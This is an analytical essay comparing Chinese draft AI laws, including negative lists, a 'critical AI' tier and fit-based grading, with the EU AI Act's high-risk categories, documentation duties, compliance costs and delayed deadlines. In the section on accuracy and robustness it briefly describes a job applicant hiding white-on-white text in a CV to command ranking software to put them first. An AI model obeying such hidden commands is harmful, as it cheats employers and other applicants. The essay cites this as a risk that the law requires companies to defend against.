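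They also copied the privacy law's vagueness about the supervisory body. Article 43 does not specify how many members it has, who appoints them, what they may see or whether they can stop a training run. The privacy law left similar questions open when it took effect in November 2021, and the Cyberspace Administration did not publish draft rules to answer some of them until August 2026. Caixin's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026) calls those rules a further step in implementing the gatekeeper provision.

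According to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), the privacy committee would need an external chair and at least seven members, at least two-thirds of them external. The company would have to send the committee's rules and membership to the regulator, which could order the company to dissolve a committee that failed to do its job. The rules would cover companies that handle the personal information of 10 million or more people and meet further criteria for their services and impact.

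A body supervising foundation models could follow the same pattern, but its members would need technical skill and access to unreleased models. A panel of five outsiders that met twice a year and relied on a slide presentation would comply with Article 43, but it would learn very little.

The annual report is also a limited check. Both the English and Chinese texts require the developer to publish it, although Jason Zhou's commentary attributes it to the independent body. It would be a company's account of its own conduct, and the draft does not require the outside members to approve it or let them add a dissent.

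The literal definition of a developer causes its worst problem in Article 43. A company that trained a foundation model and sold access to it would be a provider rather than a developer, so the article would not cover the companies it seems designed for. The drafters cannot have intended this, because it would make little sense to forbid a developer to abuse its market position, or to order it to stop serving violators, if it never served anybody.

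Article 43 covers open-source developers, but they may be unable to comply with it. In the symposium by Yang and colleagues, the law professor Han Xuzhi wrote that whoever provides an open-source model can hardly control what others do with it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has no service to cut off. The developer would also struggle to meet the recall duty in Article 34, because it may not know which companies are using the model and cannot withdraw their copies.

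Qiheng Chen criticized the draft for giving open-source models no separate treatment. In addition to objecting to the cost of compliance, he argued that open models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models proprietary. Rules that only a large company could follow would reduce that pressure. However, a dangerous model is harder to contain once anyone can download it. That risk would justify more testing before release, but Article 43 mostly adds duties that an open-source developer could not carry out after release. Later versions of the draft give open-source developers some relief.

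### Fines and leniency

Article 61, the draft's general article on fines, covers all the added duties for listed products and foundation models. For an ordinary violation, the office orders the company to correct it, issues a warning, confiscates any illegal gains and orders the company to suspend or stop offering the product. The office imposes a fine only if the company refuses to make the correction. The fine can then be up to 1 million yuan, and the managers responsible may have to pay between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each.

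In serious cases the limit of 4 percent of revenue can apply. Take a device company with revenue of 3 billion yuan in the previous year that sold the lung-scan software without any safety evaluation:

0.04 × 3 billion = 120 million yuan

The percentage gives the higher maximum for companies with revenue above 1.25 billion yuan, while the fixed limit of 50 million yuan is higher for smaller ones. The draft does not specify that the higher figure applies, so this company could argue for 50 million. The privacy law has the same fixed limit but allows 5 percent, or 150 million yuan for this company. Unlike the AI draft, it also lets regulators temporarily bar the responsible managers from senior posts.

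The fines in Article 61 apply to a range of articles that begins at Article 34, so they do not cover Article 33. A developer that skipped security testing before release, or could not trace the cause of an accident, would face no fine under Article 61 for that failure alone. The office could still fine it for breaking a related duty, such as risk management under Article 38. The omission makes Article 42 more useful, because the office could fine a listed developer directly for failing to evaluate its product or write its documentation.

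Good records could also help a developer in court. Under Article 66, a developer or provider that neglects its duties and causes damage must pay compensation unless it can prove it was not at fault. The laboratory might well prove this with a dated test result showing that it had checked the model on the type of scanner involved.

A company could avoid an administrative fine under Article 69 if an evaluation finds that its compliance system meets "effectiveness standards". The office must then treat the violation as minor and exempt the company from punishment. If the violation is a crime, prosecutors may decide not to arrest or charge anyone, or may recommend a lighter sentence. The drafters told the European Chinese Law Research Hub that they included this leniency because promoting AI development was a key aim of the law. A reasonable argument for it is that a company that expects credit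 for good controls has more reason to pay for them.

But version 1.0 goes too far by making the exemption automatic, however serious the violation. The device company's maximum fine would fall from 120 million yuan to nothing. Version 2.0, as the drafters described it, is more cautious and allows either an exemption or a lighter punishment. Version 1.0 also doesn't specify who carries out the evaluation, what the standards are or whether the compliance system must have existed before the violation. If a system built afterwards counted, a developer could delay setting up its quality management system until the office noticed and still pay no fine.

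## Later Chinese proposals and the rules in force

The CASS team revised its model law twice and kept the negative list both times. Two other groups of scholars have since published drafts that sort AI differently. One draft defines "critical AI" in its text, and the other compares what a system can do with the task it performs. None of these texts is law. The rules that bind Chinese developers are narrower and apply mainly to services offered to the public.

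### The negative list in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

They widened the listing criteria slightly. In their account to the European Chinese Law Research Hub, they named social stability and environmental protection among the interests to protect, neither of which is in the 2023 criteria. Software that controls the valves in a chemical plant would therefore be easier to list, since an attacker could use it to cause a spill. But the harm still has to start with an attack, theft or misuse, as in version 1.0.

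Version 1.0 already had permits for listed AI and registration for the rest, so the permit system changed less in version 2.0 than some summaries suggest. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) notes that version 2.0 clearly separates the two, to avoid burdens that would upset companies' expectations. The bigger change was in who can challenge the regulator. Version 2.0 lets companies contest a refusal and gives the same right to anyone else with a direct interest, who could sue to demand stricter supervision. A family living beside the chemical plant might use this right to contest the plant's permit. Under version 1.0, the family could only report unlawful work or ask for an explanation.

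In version 2.0, the drafters again added duties for listed AI and foundation models beyond the general ones. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, lists several other additions: a committee of ethics experts, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety.

The team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). Version 3.0 kept the negative list and the permits. Zhou and colleagues describe a new procedure for assessing whether laws and rules still suit the technology and its risks. If the procedure covered the negative list, it would provide the regular review that version 1.0 lacked. The new version also added protection for whistleblowers, which could matter a good deal for listed developers. An employee who knows the company skipped a safety evaluation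 may be the regulator's best source, especially if officials have no clear power to copy the company's files.

Open-source developers got real concessions in version 2.0. The drafters wanted governments and state-owned enterprises to buy open-source AI that meets national standards, and they wanted the regulator to write compliance guidance specifically for open-source developers. They also limited liability in two ways:

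- Someone who publishes a code module is not liable for damage it causes, provided they clearly disclosed what it does and its security risks.
- Someone who publishes a whole AI system can have their liability reduced or removed by proving that they governed it strictly enough and took suitable safety measures.

This distinction is sensible, because a volunteer who writes a module for reading image files cannot foresee every product that will include it. But the relief applies after something has gone wrong. The drafters did not mention any exemption from needing a permit, and a loose group of volunteers would still struggle to get one.

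Version 3.0 supports small firms through tax incentives, third-party evaluation and incentives for open-source work. The evaluation system is probably the most useful, since a company of ten people can buy a test more easily than build a testing department. A tax break may be worth little to a start-up with no profits to tax, and neither measure would shorten the wait for a permit.

### "Critical AI" in the March 2024 draft

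A month before version 2.0, seven experts published a rival text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It dropped the negative list and defined the stricter tier in the statute. The group included Cheng Ying, who had complained of overlapping reviews, and Han Xuzhi, who wanted the law to leave scientific research alone.

Article 50 puts four kinds of AI in the "critical" tier:

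- AI applied to critical information infrastructure, meaning the networks and systems on which essential services such as power and finance depend;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models whose computing power, number of parameters and extent of use pass some threshold;
- other cases set by laws and administrative regulations.

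The infrastructure category is broader than it needs to be. It depends on where people use the AI, not what it does there, so a spam filter on a grid operator's network could qualify as well as the software that balances the grid. The personal rights category almost certainly covers the lung-scan software from the earlier example. A credit-scoring model is harder to place because a bad score mainly costs people money, though its developer could not rule out an argument that it also affects their dignity.

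For foundation models, the article names three measurements but gives no figures. It is also unclear whether a model must score highly on all three. If it must, a very large unreleased model would fall outside the tier because it has no users.

Compute and parameters can also rank models differently. Take the dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Compare it with a sparse model that has a trillion parameters but uses only 30 billion of them on each token, trained on the same amount of text:

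6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The sparse model has 14 times as many parameters as the dense one but took less than half the compute. A limit on parameters might therefore cover only the sparse model, while a limit on compute might cover only the dense one.

### The duties for critical AI

Every developer and provider would have to assess security risks before offering a product, repeat the assessment after significant changes and keep the report for at least three years. They could do the assessment themselves or hire someone else. It would also have to cover whether the required ethics review took place, which would connect the two procedures that Cheng thought overlapped without merging them.

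Articles 51 to 57 add more for critical AI. The laboratory that trained the lung-scan model and the device company that sells it would each have to:

- plan and build security measures along with the system;
- set up a security management body and name a responsible person, whose contact details they publish;
- carry out a security risk assessment at least once a year, fix the problems and report to the authorities;
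- tell users about security risks and give them a suitable way to supervise the system;
- prepare an emergency plan and report incidents promptly;
- report a merger, division or dissolution.

The laboratory would also need rules for labelling its training scans and a way to audit the labels. Article 42 of the 2023 model law contains nothing this specific about how to build a listed product. But Zhang and colleagues do not explicitly require technical documentation or a quality management system. An annual assessment can find a fault, but without a record of how the laboratory built the model, the assessor might not be able to trace its cause.

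The draft fixes two faults in the model law. First, its definition of a developer covers anyone engaged in development, so a company that both trains and sells a model has both sets of duties. Second, Article 65 lets officials inspect premises and copy contracts, records and account books. The maximum fine is also higher than in the model law, at 5 percent of annual turnover or 50 million yuan, and the authorities can temporarily bar responsible managers from senior posts.

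It also gives insurers a supervisory role. An insurer may inspect a company's safety if the contract allows it, recommend improvements in writing, and raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglects its safety duties. This could work well for medical devices, where insurers can learn from past claims, but it would be less reliable for a new and rare danger that nobody has yet priced.

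Separately, Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI to make it safe through "value alignment" (training a system to act on human values) and other techniques, to test it regularly and to report the results. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. That definition would cover an ordinary chatbot, although the wording of the duty suggests a tier for the most advanced systems. The developer of a small language model could therefore have to report its safety tests even if the model falls outside the critical tier.

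The exclusions cause the most serious problem. Article 95 exempts AI research and "free and open-source AI" from the law. This protects university laboratories, as Han wanted, but a company might describe lengthy training as research and start complying only when it prepares a product. The open-source exclusion has no upper limit. DeepSeek, whose open-source approach Legal Daily praises, could publish a model far above any compute threshold the authorities set for critical AI and argue that the law did not apply.

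Article 90 suggests that the drafters had not settled whether Article 95 excludes all open-source models. It makes the provider of a foundation model share liability if the provider did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that others were using the model illegally. It then exempts open-source models, which would be unnecessary if Article 95 already excluded them all. Perhaps "free and open-source" covers only models without any commercial service attached, but the draft does not define the phrase.

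### A statutory definition and a regulator's list

Wang and colleagues call the model law centralised and precautionary, and the rival draft flexible and favourable to innovation. They emphasise that under the rival draft a developer can begin work without approval and takes on the stricter duties only after the authorities designate its AI as critical. All five authors share names with people credited on version 3.0 of the model law, so they were probably not biased towards the rival draft.

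Wang and colleagues are broadly right about the contrast between the model law and the rival draft, but they overstate it. They compare the rival draft with a requirement of advance approval for "all AI technologies", but the model law requires only a filing for unlisted AI. The rival draft also keeps some permits. Article 49 requires one wherever another law or administrative regulation does, and Article 75 requires licences for self-driving vehicles at every stage from road tests to commercial operation.

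It is also less clear than they suggest that all the stricter duties apply only after a designation. Article 53 gives providers seven working days to register after being notified that their AI is critical, but the other articles simply apply to developers and providers of critical AI. A cautious company whose product plainly fell under Article 50 would start complying before receiving a notice.

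For the lung-scan software, the two drafts compare as follows:

| | Model law 1.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts it in the stricter tier | National AI Office, by listing the product | The statute, by its effect on life; the authorities then identify it |
| Before development | Permit | No permit under this law itself |
| Before sale | Security test and safety evaluation | Security risk assessment |
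| Registration | Part of the permit system | Within seven working days of the notice |
| If the software is free and open-source | Permit still needed | Outside the law |

Under the statutory definition, the legislature chooses, at least in outline, which dangers matter most. A company that disagreed with its designation could argue that its product fit none of the four categories. Under the model law, it would have to argue about "importance" and potential harm, which leave the regulator far more discretion.

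Once published, however, a list is easier to use. The developer of a credit-scoring model can check whether "credit scoring" is on it, whereas under Article 50 the same developer has to guess what an official will think about dignity. The authorities can reduce the guesswork, because Article 62 requires them to identify critical AI and announce the results. They would also write and update the grading standards under Article 61, which are based on importance to economic and social development and on possible harm, almost the same two considerations used for the negative list. So the rival draft would probably also produce something like a list, but within statutory limits and without a general permit attached.

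In practice the larger difference is timing. If the lung-scan software missed certain tumours, a permit procedure might stop it before any patient relied on it, assuming the regulator examined the model as well as the company's paperwork. Under the rival draft, the device company could sell to hospitals for months before the notice came, with only its own assessment as a safeguard. That risk is reasonable for a product whose faults show up quickly and affect few people, but much harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

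### Zhejiang University's test of fit

Zhejiang University announced a third approach by 1 October 2026. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the drafters visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, as well as leading internet firms, and cut their text from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, argues that the danger does not come from how powerful a machine is. It comes from a mismatch between three things, which the draft grades separately:

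| What assessors grade | Levels | Examples of what they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to act | Assistance, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution | Autonomy, access to tools, ability to change the digital or physical world |
| Cognitive maturity | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled | Accuracy, handling of abnormal inputs, whether people can take over |
| Impact of the task | Low, general, high | Severity, number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible |

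The draft presumes that a task has a high impact if it involves areas such as life and health, personal freedom, education, employment, law enforcement or public safety, or if it could significantly affect many people. It also bans some uses whatever their impact.

Sun makes a good objection to fixed categories. He describes a system that can carry out a long series of operations but cannot reliably notice when something is abnormal, on a task where people could get hurt. A regulator could not tell from the system's category whether it was fit for that task. Another of his examples is medical imaging. AI can analyse huge numbers of scans quickly, but its reasoning about difficult cases is limited, so doctors should not hand those cases over to it completely. If a system performs badly, he would move it to simpler work instead of scrapping it. That adjustment is hard to make with a negative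 list, because an entry for "medical imaging" covers both easy and difficult scans.

The drawback of Sun's scheme is its complexity. Four levels of capability, four of maturity and three of impact give 48 combinations, and someone has to decide which are mismatches. Sun lists this as unfinished work, along with how to test cognitive maturity and how the assessments should affect liability for damage. Until someone settles these questions, a company could grade its product carefully and still not know its duties.

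Companies had complained of repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to all three complaints (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026). Sun presents the test of fit as a common basis for the level of supervision, access to particular uses and the division of responsibility. In principle, one assessment could replace several that cover the same facts.

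But the assessment applies to a particular version, use and environment, and the company must repeat it when the system or task changes. A firm that released three versions a year for five uses might need 15 assessments a year. Sun also rejects a single "entrance exam" and wants controls at six stages, from research to withdrawal. This may well be safer than a single approval. Whether it is less burdensome depends on how much of an old assessment a company can reuse and how many of the 48 combinations need no permission.

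Version 2.0, which the university released on 7 November 2026, concentrates on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, describes rules based on individual actions. An agent asked to compare two restaurants could not go on to order dinner. A person would have to confirm actions with serious or nearly irreversible results, such as transferring money or deleting important data, or set limits on them in advance. The companies supplying the model, the agent and its tools would each be responsible for the part they control.

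Sorting by action has an advantage over sorting by product because the same agent can be harmless when it reads a bill but lose the user money when it pays one. It does not replace a tier for developers, because a confirmation button that protects the user's bank account does little about a flaw introduced during training.

### What binds developers now

The main rules in force for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) are the interim measures of July 2023, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

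This exemption reflects a change in policy. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 as highly restrictive, covering everything from development to the finished service. Three months later, the administration and six other government bodies issued a final text that was much more favorable to innovation. The following month, the CASS team proposed requiring a permit before development, which went against the direction the government had just taken.

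Article 17 of the measures sets stricter duties for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means they could influence what people think or bring them to act together. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. A general chatbot open to everyone would almost certainly qualify, while a tool that removes background noise from recordings probably would not.

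The trigger suits the measures' focus on content. Article 4 bars services from generating material that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or spreads false and harmful information, and requires companies to take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms. But the trigger is a poor test for dangerous capabilities, because a laboratory could train the country's most powerful model and keep it for internal use without a filing, while a small company with a public chatbot had to file.

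Formally, filing is a lighter requirement than a permit. The algorithm rules that Article 17 cites give a provider 10 working days after launch to file, the same period that the 2023 model law allows for unlisted AI. However, Wang and colleagues say providers must register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a service. If officials can hold up a launch by not accepting a filing, the company faces much the same delay as it would with a permit, but without the deadlines and written reasons that a permit law would normally require.

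China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create new permits through departmental rules, which rank below laws and administrative regulations. The 2023 measures are departmental rules, so there was a legal reason to use filings instead. A negative list with permits would need a higher-ranking legal basis.

The registers held a total of 2,579 entries by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Their source divides these into 1,919 algorithms for deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), 446 for information services, 188 generative AI services and 26 local entries. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that seven generative AI services running on phones completed their filings in July 2026. In the same month, separate measures on human-like interactive AI took effect, and the authorities announced that the first stage of a clean-up campaign had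 dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks higher but requires less of developers. Its Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. These are tasks for the government, so a developer cannot violate the article by failing to test a model. Regulators may, however, cite it as a basis for more detailed rules.

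### Progress towards an AI law

By 2024, as the editors of the symposium by Yang and colleagues observed, most Chinese scholars in the field wanted faster AI legislation, but they still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. On AI, the legislature's plan for that year listed only preparatory work on projects related to its "healthy development". Wang and colleagues think the vagueness was deliberate and left room to adapt as the technology changed.

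AI legislation is on the legislature's 2026 work plan as well, and official statements have become more urgent. At the legislature's annual session that spring, Justice Minister He Rong promised to speed up research on AI legislation. In July, the NDRC, the planning agency that issues the market-access negative list, called for faster progress on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would accelerate work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). It would also improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. He promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle.

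A comprehensive law could contain a negative list, a definition of critical AI or neither. The separate rules for important uses could also create their own tiers. Wang Ruomeng did not express a preference among these options in the remarks Caixin reported. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law. No Chinese authority has enacted a negative list for AI.

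## The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The European Union has enacted the kind of list that China has only debated. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places some AI systems in a "high-risk" tier, mostly based on their intended use, and the statute itself contains the list. The Act does not require a permit, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market (reprinted in Osborne Clarke, 2026). A laboratory can therefore build a prototype of a high-risk product without seeking approval, whereas it would probably need a permit under the Chinese model law.

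The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 and changed some of their content.

### Products and uses

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws on goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The lung-scan software from the earlier example would qualify as a medical device.

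The omnibus narrowed this route. AI used only for convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would be in the tier, but software that decides where an empty lift should wait probably would not. The omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission, the EU's executive, must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law.

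The second route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it lists software that assesses a person's creditworthiness but leaves out software that detects financial fraud, so a bank could use both and have only the first in the high-risk tier.

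Suppose a company with 50 employees sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Annex III includes systems that analyse and filter job applications, so the company can tell from the text that its product is on the list. Under the Act, the company is the provider and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still escape the tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must do at least one of the following:

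- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. Ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling, so the CV company cannot use the exemption for its main product. The company could probably use it for a simpler tool that copied dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form.

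The company would make that decision itself. It would have to write down its reasons before selling the tool, register the tool in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. This duty matters because a company has an interest in finding its own product harmless, and without a register officials might not know which products to check.

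### Technical documentation

The provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV specifies what the documentation must cover, which the Chinese model law does not. For the CV company, the main contents would be:

- **The product:** its purpose, version, software and hardware requirements, and instructions for employers.
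- **The design:** how the ranking works, what it optimises for, the assumptions behind it, the computing resources used and any model bought from another company.
- **The data:** where the training CVs came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them.
- **The tests:** the data and measures used, possible discriminatory effects, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
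- **The limits:** accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended results and the arrangements for human oversight.
- **The product's later life:** risk management, changes between versions and a plan for monitoring the software after sale.

The company must also list the technical standards it applied and include its formal declaration that the product complies.

These requirements would force the company to write down awkward details. If it trained the software on an employer's past hiring decisions, for instance, it would have to record its assumption that those decisions were good. An inspector could then ask whether the employer had hired few women or few people over 50.

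Annex IV would end arguments between developers and officials over which subjects the file must cover, though it does not set the file's length. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. The omnibus extends this option to some slightly larger companies.

### The quality management system

Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality management system, which the provider must set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. They include design, quality control, testing, data management, risk management, record-keeping and monitoring the product after sale. The provider also needs procedures for reporting serious incidents and dealing with regulators and customers. It must have a plan for complying with the law, including when it changes the product, and must set out the responsibilities of managers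 and staff.

At the CV company, the procedures might require the head of data to approve each new set of training CVs and a second engineer to repeat the bias tests before every release. If an employer complained that the software had rejected all its applicants from one university, a named person would have to investigate, and the company would check whether other customers had the same problem.

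The Act originally let only firms with fewer than ten employees meet some of these requirements in a simplified way. The omnibus extends this to all small and medium-sized companies, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. A start-up partly owned by a large company might therefore not qualify. Any provider may match its procedures to its size, as long as the procedures are rigorous enough for the product to comply.

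### Testing and conformity assessment

Article 9 makes testing part of continuous risk management. The provider identifies the risks of using the system as intended, then those of foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures to reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The CV software might rank people with career breaks too low, which would hurt many mothers. An employer might also misuse it by rejecting everyone outside the top 20 without reading their applications.

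The company must test the software before sale against measures and thresholds it set in advance. For example, it might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year career break and require the average difference in rank to stay below a chosen limit. Setting the limit first prevents the company from seeing a bad result and then deciding it is good enough. But the Act does not fix the limit, so a company could choose one that is easy to meet.

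Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must state the software's accuracy in the instructions and protect the software against manipulation. An applicant might, for instance, use white text on a white page to hide a command to rank their CV first.

Article 43 then requires a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does this alone. The CV company checks its quality system against Article 17 and its documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and registers the product.

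Among the Annex III uses, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have approved for this work. Annex I products follow the procedure in their own safety laws, so a notified body would normally assess the lung-scan software.

The lack of an outside check is the main weakness of the system for recruitment software. The authorities can demand the documents and training data, but would probably do so only after employers had used the software on real applicants. However, the company does not have to wait for an official decision, and it needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification. The Chinese model law would require a new permit application after a change in risk, even if the product became safer.

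### What compliance costs

The most detailed cost estimates predate the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced them in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission while it was preparing its proposal.

The researchers estimated the cost of the requirements on each product from German government tables of how long administrative tasks take and an hourly wage of €32, then added the cost of outside data, services and extra staff. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, the total was €29,277, or about 17 percent of the development cost. Documents and record-keeping accounted for €4,390 of this, and robustness and accuracy for €10,733. These figures are for a company that was not already doing any of the work. The researchers expected normal business practice and experience to reduce them by about 36 percent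 by 2025.

They estimated the quality system separately, mainly from interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. At a workshop, six of the 11 people who responded considered his figures the most realistic. The table gives the costs with and without an existing quality system. (The study's own table has these two column headings the wrong way round.)

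| Cost for a company with 100 employees | No existing system | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Set up and audit information security | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Document the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Document one product and have it reviewed | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
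| **Total one-off cost** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |
| **Annual upkeep** | **€71,400** | **€71,400** |

The upkeep is €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company with 50 employees and no existing system would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, assuming that half of most set-up costs do not depend on company size.

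That is too high for the CV company, because the final Act does not require outside audits of recruitment software. Without the audits and the outside review, the same method gives about €156,000 to €231,000. But the study leaves out legal advice. It found that lawyers charge €250 to €1,600 an hour, so 100 hours would add €25,000 to €160,000. Most experts at the workshop also considered €32 an hour too low for AI staff. At twice that wage, the full-time employee alone would cost €124,800 a year.

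### The dispute over existing quality systems

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, used the study to argue that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. It also said one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, rejected both figures.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) is convincing on the €30 billion. The Center had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. Even with its highest forecast of AI investment, the study's annual totals for Europe from 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, excluding the cost of setting up quality systems.

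CEPS is less convincing about the €400,000 figure. It complained that the Center had probably just added the highest set-up cost to the annual upkeep, but the study also adds the two, and gives a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no existing system.

The better objection to counting the cost of a quality system is that many companies already have one. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left the cost out of their impact assessment because most companies making AI had such systems, so including it would be "misleading". Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended counting it.

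The Commission's assumption is doubtful for small companies, which the study describes as less likely to have a quality system. Even an existing system saves less than half of the one-off cost, between €75,250 and €155,250 in the table. The study is inconsistent about upkeep. Its text treats the full-time employee as normal practice for a company with an existing system, but its table includes that employee in the company's extra costs. Without that cost, the extra upkeep would be only €9,000 a year.

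Later estimates also depend heavily on the method. A 2022 analysis, summarised by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, estimated the cost for a small or medium-sized AI provider at about €4 million when calculated as a share of the AI market, and at €301,200 using an alternative method. The lower estimate fell to €229,444 if the company used publicly supported innovation hubs and testing facilities.

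BSI (2025), a certification company, has since published prices for outside assessment. It lists €545 an hour for extra work on changing a certificate, whereas the 2021 study assumed €300 to €400 an hour for audits and reviews.

The burden is much lighter for the largest developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that documentation, quality management and evaluations under a draft article on general-purpose models would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build one. The estimate assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months and a second outside evaluation after the first failed.

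The fine may give a small company little reason to spend money on compliance. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is *lower*. If the CV company had a turnover of €5 million, it would risk a fine of at most €150,000, slightly less than the lowest estimate of its first-year costs. The authorities' power to take the product off the market is probably the stronger threat. Some small companies told the 2021 researchers that they might avoid making regulated AI altogether.

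### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. Under the adopted omnibus, they apply from:

- **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses, including recruitment and credit scoring;
- **2 August 2028** for Annex I products, including medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The Commission had proposed that the start date depend on when these were ready, but according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the final text sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

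Systems already on the market get a further concession. If the CV company starts selling its software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products early and put off improvements. If the software is intended for public authorities, such as a city council hiring staff, the company must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

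*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The omnibus does leave the core duties on risk management, testing and documentation in place. But "cosmetic" seems a little too strong, because the omnibus lets a company with 50 employees simplify parts of its quality system, which only the smallest firms could do before.

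### How well the list ages

The strongest argument for a list of uses is that companies can predict their duties. When the Commission consulted the public on an earlier outline of its policy, at least 74 of 408 position papers called its definition of "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement. Annex III is much clearer, at least for a product with one obvious purpose. The CV company knows its duties before it writes any code, and no compute measurement or capability test could change them.

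A list also reflects that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Renda and colleagues concluded that risks to fundamental rights depend heavily on the context and the specific use. For example, a program that ranks films can make frequent mistakes without affecting anyone's employment.

But legislators can list only the uses they think of. In 2026 they added bans on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, citing developments since the Act's adoption. Those bans belong to the Act's separate list of prohibited practices, but a list of high-risk uses can become outdated in the same way.

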